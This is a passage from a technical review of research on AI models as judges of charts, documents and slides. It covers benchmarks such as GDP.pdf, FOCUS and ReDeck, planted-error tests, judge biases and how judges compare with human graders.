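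Scores have risen slowly since July. On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* in late November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with 35% and GPT-6 Astra had 34.2%. As with Chartography, 100 items are too few to rank the leading models reliably. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, had a similar top score that month, with Gemini 4 Neon at 33.4%.

Progress on charts has been much faster. This table sets the leaderboard scores beside the same models' scores on Chartography.

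| Model | Chartography | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.1% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 10% |

Claude Opus 5.5 improves on Opus 5 by a large margin on Chartography but by less than 7 points on GDP.pdf. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on charts and trails it slightly on documents. A likely reason is that better chart reading helps little when a question depends on a footnote or an exclusion clause. Any training for Chartography's style of question may also contribute.

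### How the answers go wrong

The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headings. In a question about employee benefits, one model used the row for the wrong length of service, a locating error of the kind that Huang and colleagues found in web images of tables. Another model found the right row but reported numbers that weren't in it. It may have misread the cells or made the numbers up.

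With charts, models often found the right figure but misread the curve. One engineering question requires reading a value from a plot with logarithmic scales, and the models that failed it gave values well outside the plausible range of the curves. Log scales were a problem in the engineering questions generally, which adds a little to the limited evidence on how models handle them.

Skipped footnotes caused many of the other failures. In the bereavement-leave question, a footnote changes the date for Mastercard and removes it from the first five companies. Most models never used the footnote and returned a list in the wrong order. In an insurance question, models identified the driver at fault and read the clause that grants coverage, but stopped before the exclusions that removed it. A judge that skipped the revenue slide's footnote would make the same kind of mistake.

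Models also answered from general knowledge instead of the document. Every model that answered a question about drilling a titanium alloy recommended brad-point bits, which the document advises against, though they are a reasonable recommendation in general. A judge that did the same could fail a report for correctly following its source.

In a property valuation, all the models in the first round took the word "PENDING" in the registration date column to mean that some sale prices were uncertain, though it had no bearing on the prices. Some models quoted sections of a deed that a later amendment had replaced. On floor plans, models reported light fittings in rooms that had none. In an insurance example, Surge AI found that models placed a house inside a storm's hail zone when the map showed it outside, and then presented their conclusions in a tidy table.

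Garre and colleagues found that document length was a poor predictor of difficulty. Several of the hardest items were one-line questions about a single table or figure. They also found that most failures were hard to classify as either perception or reasoning errors. In the insurance example, the models could read the exclusions but never searched for them.

Small type probably had a limited effect, since the models received the original PDFs and OpenAI's API, for one, also extracts the text. A judge that gets only page images would have to read the same footnotes without the extracted text.

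Like misread chart values, many of these mistakes would be hard to spot in a judge's explanation, because the clause or number the model cites is usually in the document, but a different one applies to the question.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Surge AI tested each candidate question for GDP.pdf on several leading models and kept it only if at least two made a major error, such as a wrong final answer or an invented claim. The benchmark's pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often models succeed on ordinary documents.

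Suppose an insurance adjuster collects 1,000 questions from a month's work. Models always answer 900 of them correctly and get the other 100 right 30% of the time. A model would be right 93% of the time overall. The screening rule would discard the 900 easy questions and keep most of the hard ones. The same model would score about 30% on the remaining questions.

The mix of easy and hard questions in real work could be more or less favorable than the mix tested here. Garre and colleagues don't report how many candidate questions they rejected, so readers can't calculate an error rate on everyday documents from the 30.7% pass rate. They acknowledge that the pass rates describe adversarially selected tasks, but argue that a range of 2% to 30.7% doesn't support unsupervised use. The pass rates alone aren't enough to establish that, because a developer would also need to know how often such questions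 come up in the work being graded.

Screening can also select flawed questions, since a mistake in the answer key makes good models appear to fail. The researchers tried to prevent this by removing ambiguous questions, checking that each reference answer met its rubric, and reviewing by hand every failure they discuss.

The selection distorts comparisons between models less, because they all face the same questions, and the failures are real. A developer who wants to know how a judge will do on quarterly reports could test it for these failures, such as missing a footnote that changes the answer. To estimate the judge's error rate, the developer could use a random sample of reports rather than the hardest ones.

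## Tests that plant errors and check whether the judge notices

In a planted-error test, the tester puts a known flaw into a piece of work and checks whether the judge's verdict gets worse. Unlike a question-answering benchmark, the test doesn't point the model at a detail. For the revenue slide, a tester could change the title's 12% to 21%, leave everything else alone, and have the judge grade both versions. If both get 4 out of 5, the judge either missed the error or didn't act on it.

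### The two halves of FOCUS

Khan and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind, called FOCUS, in April 2026. It has 4,089 altered outputs covering 40 kinds of alteration. Of the outputs, 3,097 contain a real error and 992 contain an edit, such as a paraphrase, that shouldn't affect the grade.

In the first half, the judge sees an image, a question about it and a written answer that contains the error. One answer describes cupcakes on a shelf, and the altered version changes their rainbow sprinkles to chocolate. In the second half, the judge sees a written instruction and an image that a model generated from it, and the error is in the image. One instruction asks for a knife to the right of a basket, and the altered image shows the knife on the left.

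The format of the second half is closer to grading a rendered slide, because the judge has to check an image against a written brief. Its content is less similar, since most of the images are scenes rather than documents. The first half is a better match for checking a title or written summary against the chart it describes, which is one part of the job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers and devised the errors, and Gemini 3 Pro Image made and edited the pictures. People then reviewed every alteration and kept only those that were subtle but still deserved a lower score. The results therefore apply to errors that are hard to spot, and a judge would probably catch more of the mistakes in ordinary work.

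### How often an error left the verdict unchanged

The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all of which now have successors. In both single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison, each judge used four prompts: a plain one, one with a general rubric, one that asked for separate verdicts on several aspects (such as relevance, clarity and grounding in the image), and one that combined the aspects with rubrics. The table gives the lowest and highest share of missed errors across the judges and prompts.

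| Format | What counted as a miss | Text about an image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | The score stayed the same | 24.6–47.6% | 32.1–56.3% |
| Pairwise comparison | The judge didn't choose the original alone | 11.6–22.8% | 17.7–36.1% |
| Reference-guided scoring | The altered version got full marks | 15.1–21.8% | 21.7–30.0% |

Judges missed more errors in images than in text in every format. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest in nearly all pairwise set-ups, though it may have had an advantage because it devised the errors.

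The prompt mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest and lowest miss rates in the table's first range, missing 47.6% of the text errors with a general rubric and 24.6% when it scored separate aspects.

Some of these misses are debatable. In 174 of the 1,253 text errors, the alteration only removes detail, for example by calling an orange tabby cat a "feline". Nothing in the altered answer is false, so a reasonable grader might leave the score unchanged. Even if the judges missed all 174, these cases would account for only 14 percentage points of the miss rate.

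Khan and colleagues ran their main tests at the highest reasoning setting, then repeated the best-performing set-ups at lower ones. In single-answer scoring, more reasoning helped with text, but for images the medium setting was best and the high setting missed more errors. In pairwise comparison, the judges generally did worse with more reasoning on both text and images. Using maximum reasoning for every grade may therefore make a judge worse.

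### Harmless edits also change the score

The figures for single-answer scoring count any change in the score, up or down, as a detection, so a judge whose scores vary at random would appear to catch many errors. The harmless edits provide a check on this, because a good judge would leave most of those scores unchanged.

The next table shows how often the score changed after each kind of edit to the text answers. Each figure is 100% minus the published share of scores that did not change.

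| Judge | Real error, plain prompt | Harmless edit, plain prompt | Real error, separate aspects | Harmless edit, separate aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their scores about as often after a harmless paraphrase as after a real error. The gap between the two rates was less than about 5 points, which could be chance with this many examples. For Gemini and Qwen, the gap was 8 to 11 points. On generated images, it was 5 to 14 points for all four judges and all four prompts.

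Results on harmless edits weaken the case for scoring separate aspects. Switching Claude Opus 4.6 from the general rubric to a prompt that scores each aspect separately raised the rate at which its score changed by 23 percentage points after real errors and by 22 after harmless edits. Part of the reason is how the test counts detections. It records a miss only if the scores on all the relevant aspects stay the same, so each extra aspect adds another chance for an accidental change to count as a detection.

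A rough correction, like the one for guessing on true-or-false questions, can account for score changes that happen without the judge noticing an error. Suppose a judge always changes its score when it notices an error, and otherwise changes it as often as it does after a harmless edit. With the plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have noticed about 26% of the text errors, Qwen3.5 19%, GPT-5.4 8% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%, each with a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

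Those figures are probably too pessimistic. A judge might take two points off for a real error and change the score by half a point in either direction for a paraphrase, and both would count the same. Counting only the scores that fell would help settle this, as would having the judge grade an identical answer twice. Even so, in nearly every single-answer set-up, at least a quarter of the text errors and a third of the image errors went unpenalized, because the score didn't change.

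Pairwise comparison has a similar problem. Judges should call a tie between an original and a harmless paraphrase, but they picked a winner in at least 77% of such text pairs. If Khan and colleagues counted these verdicts the same way they counted verdicts on real errors, that winner was the original. In that case, the judges preferred the original to a harmless paraphrase about as often as they preferred it to a version with an error, and some of their apparent success at finding errors could come from a general preference for the unedited wording.

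Judges given a reference answer withheld full marks from 78–85% of the text answers with errors, but also from 74–83% of those with harmless edits. A grading system that passes only perfect scores would therefore have failed most of the harmless paraphrases. The test was also easier than real grading, because the reference was the original answer, identical to the altered one except for the edit. When the researchers used a freshly written reference for the text answers, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. For images, using a different but equally correct reference picture lowered both judges' miss rates.

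### Reading the image correctly and still following the text

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge misses an error because it misreads the image, and how often it can read the image correctly but still accepts what the answer claims. In both cases the judge fails to penalise an answer that contradicts the image, which they call "perceptual judgment bias".

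In one test, researchers took correct answers about images and made copies in which only a visual detail was wrong, such as a colour, a count or a position. They counted an error whenever the judge didn't rank the correct answer above the altered one. They also asked the judge about the image directly. They blamed the error on misreading the image if the judge got that question wrong, and concluded that it had followed the answer's text despite what it could see if it got the question right.

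| Judge | Misread the image | Read it correctly but followed the text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

For both judges, more than half of the errors were of the second kind. A judge making this kind of error on the revenue slide would answer "56" when asked for the height of the 2025 bar, then accept a summary that gives revenue as $65 million.

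The split is valid only if the direct question fairly tests what the judge saw while grading. A judge reviewing a whole answer may never look at the detail that the question points to, so some errors in the second column may be errors in details that the judge never checked. A lucky guess on the direct question would also move an error from the first column to the second. Both models have only about 7 billion parameters, and the proportions could be quite different for a leading model of late 2026.

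When an answer contained faulty reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail, the judges chose the correct answer more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell by over 10% when the visual detail was the only error. This is a problem for grading charts, because Garre and colleagues found that models that misread a chart often reason soundly from the wrong number. A report written by such a model would contain the kind of error these judges were worst at catching.

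### Training a judge on planted errors

Park and colleagues also used planted errors to train the judge. For each of about 3,000 image questions, they prepared three answers: a correct one, one with a wrong visual detail, and one with both a wrong detail and bad reasoning. The judge had to rank all three. It received a full reward for the right order, two thirds if it swapped two neighbours, one third for a worse order, and nothing for a complete reversal. They wanted the judge to mark down a visual error even when the argument around it was fluent.

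After training, Flex-Judge's error rate on the planted-error test fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Misreadings fell to 6.7%, and cases where it followed the text fell to 7.6%. The planted errors in training and testing were of the same type, so the improvement on other types may be smaller.

A separate comparison suggests that most of the judge's wider improvement didn't depend on the planted errors. Before training, its scores had a 0.404 correlation with human scores on a general benchmark. Training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 0.454. Using the planted errors instead gave 0.458, and adding the three-way ranking gave 0.476. Training on ordinary pairs alone therefore produced about two thirds of the total gain.

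On the benchmark's chart questions, the trained judge's correlation with human scores rose from 0.513 to 0.545, but its agreement with people on which of two answers was better, excluding ties, fell from 56.4% to 54.6%. A second judge, based on Qwen3-VL 4B, improved slightly on both measures. These agreement rates are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and GPT-4o's rate was only 51.3%.

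### Preferring the fuller answer

The altered answers in these tests are nearly identical to the originals, whereas real answers differ in many ways at once, and one is usually more detailed. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that judges favour the more detailed answer even when the image contradicts it, which they call informativeness bias.

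One test measured how often judges agreed with human preferences with and without the image, using 7,756 pairs of answers to questions about images. GPT-4o agreed 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 66.9% to 64.9%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that a judge can appear moderately competent while barely using the image.

To find out what the judges were relying on, the researchers had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and pick the more informative one. Its choices matched those of human annotators in 91% of a sample. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the answer GPT-4o had picked.

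| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% |

People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. A rule that always chose that answer, without looking at the image or checking any facts, would have scored 68%, slightly better than either judge.

Some gap between the two columns is reasonable, because a judge that can't settle a case from the image does well to choose the fuller answer if fuller answers are usually better. But GPT-4o's 26.3% is far worse than guessing, and the researchers show examples in which a judge answered the question correctly on its own and then chose the answer that contradicted its own. Length explains only part of the gap. When the researchers padded the shorter answer until the two were about equally long, GPT-4o's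 gap narrowed from 59 points to 45. The researchers corrected human preferences they considered mistaken before running the tests, so the figures depend partly on their own judgement.

If one revenue slide has only a title and a chart, and another adds the unsupported callout "driven by 18% growth in services", a judge with this bias would probably choose the second. Training on such choices would reward a model for adding plausible but unsupported figures.

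### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which needs no training. The judge first checks each answer against the image, correcting errors and removing claims that the image doesn't support. It then merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the two original answers with it. In one example, an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747, although the exact model isn't clear from the picture. The merged text describes the plane as a commercial airliner whose exact model can't be confirmed, so the unsupported claim now counts against the answer.

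BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall agreement with people from 66.5% to 75.8%, above the 68% from the simple rule. A more obvious method, in which the judge writes its own answer first and uses it as the reference, lowered agreement to 65.1%. Judges using that method marked down correct details because their own answer hadn't mentioned them. BIRCH avoids this by starting from the candidates' own claims. Its one extra step about doubled the time per comparison in a test with a small model.

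BIRCH reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o with BIRCH still agreed with them only 45.3% of the time.

BIRCH also depends on the judge reading the image correctly while it makes the corrections. In one failure, the judge didn't correct an answer that gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the wrong figure went into the merged text used as the standard for judging both answers. Unit mistakes like this are common in financial work. Gains were smaller for models with weaker vision, which suggests that BIRCH mainly helps a judge use what it can already see.

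### One fact and several facts

A deliverable usually has to be right in several places at once. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could manage this when describing 1,038 crowded images, including documents, charts, tables and app screens. A text-only judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each description against a list of criteria. An average of 3.9 criteria per image were essential facts, and a description that missed any of them scored zero. Otherwise, it scored from 0 to 100% on an average of 6.4 other details that models often get wrong.

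Models got most individual facts right, but they got all of the essential facts right for a much smaller share of images. The gap was narrower for stronger models. Some gap is inevitable when several facts must all be right, so the result doesn't show that models have particular difficulty combining them. GPT-5.5 had a similar gap on GDP.pdf, where it met most of the criteria but passed few of the items.

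The table gives the average scores of four models on three kinds of image.

| Model | Documents | Charts and tables | App screens, web pages and dashboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.6% | 76.2% | 54.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 73.6% | 72.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 70.6% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 64.5% | 59.5% |

An image scores zero if the model misses any essential fact, so a model's overall score can't be higher than the share of images for which it got every essential fact right. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore did so for at least 76% of the charts and tables. That is far above its 35.9% on Chartography, where experts asked for precise readings from specialist charts. A description can state the main trend and a few printed values without estimating the height of any bar.

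The ranking may favour companies whose models helped build the test. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 wrote the reference descriptions, and Wei and colleagues dropped any image on which the three couldn't agree. Gemini 3 Pro then drafted the criteria. Newer Gemini and Seed models lead the table overall, perhaps partly because they describe images much as their predecessors did. Dropping the disputed images would also have removed some of the hardest ones.

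The models in this test weren't grading anything. They also had to choose what to mention without seeing the criteria, so leaving out a fact they had read correctly counted as a failure, just like misreading it.

### What carries over to charts and tables

None of these studies put an error into a business chart and asked a judge to grade it. FOCUS comes closest. It includes 62 text answers that misread structured content such as charts, tables and signs, 86 that contain a wrong number, and 93 images with mislabelled symbols or diagrams, which together make up about 8% of its errors. Khan and colleagues report miss rates only for broader categories, not separately for charts or tables.

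In one example, a station's departure board lists one train as cancelled and the next as delayed. The altered answer attaches each status to the wrong train, the same confusion of rows that models show in dense tables. In another, a billboard gives a city's target as a 25% increase in people who walk or cycle to work. The altered answer uses 20% and redoes all the arithmetic to match, so a judge that checks only the calculation will find nothing wrong.

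Charts and tables are likely to be harder than most of FOCUS. A judge can notice chocolate sprinkles in place of rainbow ones by looking at one clearly visible object, but to catch a wrong figure in the revenue slide's appendix, it has to find one cell among 96 and read it exactly. A bar without a printed value is even harder to check. But the FOCUS prompts didn't include the expected values, whereas a specific rubric criterion would.

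Pairwise comparison may have less of an advantage when the judge compares decks from different models. FOCUS compared versions that differed in a single edit, which makes the difference easy to find. Two decks from different models will differ on every slide, and a judge could prefer the fuller deck without checking its figures. Miss rates for documents could be higher or lower than those in FOCUS, and tests on altered slides measure them more directly.

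## Tests of how well models read slides

A slide can combine small type, tables and pictures in a layout that a judge may also have to grade. The native file records exactly what is on the slide, so researchers can check a model's reading of the image against it. Kang and colleagues did this in October 2025 with models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Recovering a slide from its image

Kang and colleagues tested models on 1,948 slides from 100 public decks. They extracted the position, size, wording and styling of all 11,901 elements from the PowerPoint files. Each model received one slide at a time in a frame of 960 by 540 pixels and had to list every text box, rectangle, line, image and table in a fixed data format. The format had no field for charts, so the test didn't measure how well models read bar heights.

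Software matched the elements in each model's list to those in the true list. It gave every possible pair a difference score based on the distance between the two boxes and how much they differed in size and wording, then chose the set of pairs with the lowest total score. It discarded pairs that were too dissimilar. Unmatched elements counted as missed if they were in the true list and as invented if they were in the model's.

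F1 combines the share of listed elements that are real with the share of real elements that the model found. If a slide has 100 elements and a model lists 100, of which 72 are correct, the model's F1 is 0.72. Two of the paper's five models are GPT-5 at different reasoning settings.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element matching (F1) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
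| Text (F1) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Overlap of listed and true boxes (1 is exact) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Font family correct | 17% | 33% | 32% | 41% | 42% |
| Average error in type size (points) | 5.9 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

Even the best models missed or misplaced more than a quarter of the elements, and extra reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.

GPT-4.1 often failed to return valid data, especially for slides with many elements. Its output was valid for about 93% of slides with up to eight elements, 72% with nine to 16, 33% with 17 to 32, and 18% with more than 32, though the last figure comes from only 66 attempts. When Kang and colleagues counted only valid answers, GPT-4.1's matching score rose from 0.59 to 0.71, almost level with o3, though on an easier mix of slides. Part of its difficulty with full slides was therefore producing a long,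 correctly formatted list. o3 and GPT-5 returned valid data at least 99.5% of the time, however full the slide was.

### Position, fonts and wording

For all the models except GPT-4o, the centre of a matched box was off by an average of 4% of the slide's diagonal. That is about 44 pixels, or 0.6 inches on the revenue slide, nearly five times the height of its footnote. A judge with errors that large couldn't use its coordinates to check whether the title lines up with the chart. It might still detect a misalignment from the image without using coordinates, but this test didn't measure that.

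Calibri accounts for 34% of the text boxes in the decks, so a model that always answered "Calibri" would have scored about as well on fonts as GPT-4.1 or o3. Models were much better at naming a font's broad group, with o3 and GPT-5 correct 98% of the time. Their errors in type size would make a minimum-size rule hard to apply, although large titles may account for much of the average error. GPT-4o had a lower error in type size, but it matched fewer elements, so its average covers a smaller set.

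The text score penalizes misread numbers only lightly. Before measuring how similar a model's text was to the original, the software removed punctuation, which can erase the difference between 5.6 and 56. If a model misread the revenue slide's title as "Revenue grew 21% in 2025", the wording would still be about 96% similar to the original.

Low resolution may account for part of the error. Small footnotes are barely legible at 960 by 540 pixels, and the details that distinguish Calibri from Arial are even smaller. Low resolution is unlikely to explain the position errors, because a box 44 pixels out of place is easy to see at this resolution. Kang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with larger images, so how much low resolution contributed is unknown.

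### Damaging slides by known amounts

The second experiment tested the same models as judges. Kang and colleagues rebuilt 234 of the slides from the extracted data and damaged them in ten steps, from slight to severe. They did this separately for three aspects:

- **Geometry:** They moved and resized elements. A typical sideways shift was about 54 pixels at the first step and 192 at the last.
- **Style:** They changed fonts, type sizes and colours, and faded some text into the background.
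- **Text:** They introduced typing errors, affecting about 4% of characters at the first step and 25% at the last. They also deleted some text boxes and added irrelevant ones.

The text rules had an option to restore the original numbers afterwards. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether judges notice garbled wording, and provides little evidence about whether they notice wrong figures, such as 21% in place of 12%.

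Each judge scored a slide on one aspect at a time, so the prompt directed it to the kind of damage present. A judge grading a whole deck would have less guidance about which flaws to look for.

The scores were poor estimates of how much damage there was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the damage implied by a score differed from the true setting by an average of 0.34, while guessing 0.5 every time would have given an average error of 0.27. The error was this large partly because the severity scale is arbitrary. The first step, moving every box by 54 pixels, already spoils a slide, so a judge could reasonably deduct many marks for it. A more useful test is whether the scores put the slides in the right order.

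### Five points or a hundred

Kang and colleagues had each judge use both a 5-point and a 100-point scale, and measured tracking and consistency. Tracking is the rank correlation between the amount of damage and the score, where 1 means that more damage always brings a lower score. Consistency is the share of increases in damage at which the score didn't rise.

| Aspect | Change in tracking with 100 points | Consistency, 5 points | Consistency, 100 points |
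|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | No clear gain | 0.87–0.95 | 0.62–0.73 |
| Style | No clear gain | 0.88–0.98 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Text | GPT-5, high: 0.51 to 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88–0.92 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions because of ties. Suppose a judge sees five versions of the revenue slide with more and more typing errors. On the 5-point scale it might give 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The score never rises, so consistency is perfect, but the judge has treated the first three versions as equally good. A judge that gave every slide a 4 would also be perfectly consistent, though its scores wouldn't distinguish good slides from bad ones. On the 100-point scale the judge might give 82, 77, 79, 64 and 58. These scores follow the damage more closely, but the rise from 77 to 79 counts against consistency.

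On a five-point scale, a few more typing errors may not lower a score from 4 to 3, so the finer scale helps with text. Displaced boxes and clashing colours probably lower the score enough to show up on five points, in which case the extra points mostly add noise. These results favour a coarse scale for layout and style and a finer one for wording, at least with the models tested.

The judges also disagreed most about text. For geometry and style, the correlation between two judges' scores on equally damaged slides was often 0.8 to 0.9. For text, the highest correlation was about 0.55, between GPT-5's two reasoning settings.

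Kang and colleagues didn't test why judge models differed more on wording than on layout. One likely reason is that the text criteria, which included clarity, plain language and concision, are more subjective than whether a box is in the wrong place. Another is that judges must read small type to spot typos, and some read it better than others. A developer who switches judge models should therefore expect scores for wording to change more than scores for layout.

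### Putting slides back in order

Kang and colleagues also shuffled whole decks and asked the models to restore the order. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two orderings, was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 0 is what random guessing gives and 1 is a perfect match. At 0.12, a model put 56% of slide pairs in the right order. The models recovered much of the text on individual slides but couldn't work out how the presentation developed, so the problem is more one of comprehension than of perception. Some decks may also have several sensible orders. Still, a model with this weakness would be a poor choice for grading a criterion such as "the argument builds logically from slide to slide".

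### When the model also receives the file's data

Some published scores on slides are much higher. *PPTBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,439 tasks based on 958 government presentations. GPT-4o, which had an element-matching F1 of 0.44 in the Microsoft test, scored 95.9% on detecting slide elements and their properties and 94.0% on multiple-choice questions about the content.

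PPTBench gave models a screenshot of each slide and structured data listing its text, positions and sizes. The answers to the detection questions came from the same data, so a model could often look them up without using the image. Detection scores fell substantially when the data was removed, so the high scores are good evidence that models can use a slide's data but weak evidence that they can read the image.

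Some tasks still required visual or spatial judgement. In one failure, a model picked the small box with the slide number as the dominant element instead of the large block of text in the middle. In another, it read a pie chart's labels but chose the wrong slice as the largest.

### Finding design flaws

A grader usually has to find what is wrong with a slide. *SlideAudit* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,400 slides, three quarters of which the researchers deliberately altered. Trained annotators marked design flaws such as cluttered layout, hidden content and poor contrast. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to find 19 types of flaw in a sample of 200 slides.

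Changing the prompt improved GPT-4o's scores more than adding data about the slides did. With only a general request to look for problems, its average F1 was 0.476. Listing and defining all the flaw types raised it to 0.634, while a description of the objects and their coordinates added only 0.021. The best set-up fell to 0.578 on the full set of slides. The highest score a model could reach is uncertain, because the annotators agreed only modestly about which flaws were present.

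The list also reduced false alarms. In a follow-up with 50 slides, three design students judged that 34.6% of the flaws GPT-4o named without the list were wrong, compared with 9.6% with it. Definitions alone may not be enough for other material, since Seto and colleagues found many false alarms on charts without flaws even when they provided definitions.

Locating a flaw was harder than naming it. When GPT-4o named a flaw correctly, its box and the annotators' box had an average overlap of only 0.248, on the same scale as the figures above.

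### Layout tests in 2026

The 2026 tests focus on layout flaws and don't repeat the element-recovery test, so there is no direct measure of how much newer models have improved at element recovery. PointerBench's spreadsheet results suggest that newer models locate things much more accurately than older ones.

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate slides from 0 to 5 for four flaws that human annotators had already marked. The table gives the chance that a model rated a flawed slide worse than a sound one. Random guessing would give 0.50.

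| Flaw | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Software rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong slide proportions | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Too much empty space | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Overlapping or overflowing elements | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Lopsided layout | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The smaller models were barely better than chance at spotting overlaps. The rules did better on all four flaws, but the same researchers designed them to detect those flaws. The rules still missed some of what people marked.

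GPT-5.4 appears to do better when the prompt names specific violations. In *ReDeck* (2026), it looked at one rendered slide at a time and listed any violations of four kinds, including overlapping elements. In 92% of cases, it agreed with a program that reads the slide's layout code on whether the slide was clean.

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a far worse result. A VLM working from screenshots rated 14 of 15 dense academic figures "perfect", while software that measured the layout found only three without defects. One of the "perfect" figures had two section titles printed on top of each other.

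Li and Shi argue that a better prompt would not fix this, because the screenshot crops out anything beyond the frame and small overlaps are too fine for the model to see. They are right about the cropping. If the revenue slide's footnote slid off the bottom edge, the judge could only guess that it had existed. But their judge was checking whether the figures met a list of content requirements, so it may have seen some of the overlaps without failing the slides for them. The *ReDeck* result suggests that naming the defects in the prompt can help with those inside the frame, although the *ReDeck* slides may also have been less crowded.

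The same weakness can make revisions worse. When Li and Shi had a model revise slides using a VLM's review of screenshots, layout defects increased, but they fell by 73% when the feedback came from the measuring software.

In *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, on defects that arose by accident. They examined 3,149 slides that an AI system had visibly changed and found that the edits had introduced a serious visual defect in 116 (3.7%). Luna flagged 69 of the 88 defective slides used in the test, and two people who hadn't seen the labels flagged 50 and 66. Because all 88 slides had defects, the comparison doesn't show how often Luna raises false alarms. The people and the model could also see each slide as it was before the edit, which a judge grading a finished deck usually can't. Many of the defects that people missed involved a page number, a footer or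 a web address.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to detect these defects in images of 960 by 540 pixels, the same size Kang and colleagues used. Its accuracy rose from about 60% to 93%. Images of that size are therefore detailed enough to show many layout defects, and the untrained model's errors came largely from how it used the images. The training and test slides had similar artificial defects, so accuracy on ordinary decks may be lower.

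## Comparisons of model judges with human graders

To test how well a model judges overall quality, researchers have people grade the same work and measure how closely the two sets of grades match. They need human grades because a deck's native file lets software check whether a model found a text box but doesn't record how good the deck is. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the model's scores rise in a straight line with people's and 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. Some studies instead count how often the model and the people reach the same verdict, or report the average gap between their scores.

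### Layout faults on rendered slides

Some of the best evidence for model judges comes from *ReDeck*, in which GPT-5.4 looked for four layout faults on rendered slides. The researchers checked the model against software and also had two people label 150 slides. The raters settled their disagreements before seeing the model's verdicts.

In the table, recall is the share of faulty slides that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged slides that had the fault. The paper doesn't report precision, so it was calculated from the paper's other figures. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the two raters agreed beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

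| Fault | Recall | Precision | Sound slides passed | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 86% | 88% | 92% | 0.78 |
| Text cut off | 84% | 86% | 90% | 0.74 |
| Overlapping elements | 78% | 82% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Element beyond the slide's edge | 89% | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Image cut off | 80% | 82% | 89% | 0.71 |

The model did worst on overlaps, where the raters also agreed least, and missed more than a fifth of them.

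Precision would be much lower on ordinary decks, where faults are rarer than in this sample, in which about 40% of the slides had one. Suppose that only 50 slides in 1,000 have a fault. At the same rates, the model would flag 43 of those 50, but also 76 of the 950 sound slides. Nearly two thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and a terminal grader would deny the mark to every sound slide it flagged.

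The figures for individual faults are less certain than the overall figure. They imply that each of the four faults appeared on about 40% of the slides, which is also the share that had at least one fault. That is possible only if almost every faulty slide had all four, or if the researchers used a different mix of slides for each fault. None of the four faults requires the model to read a number, so the results are little evidence of whether it would notice a wrong one.

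### Grading against a correct deck

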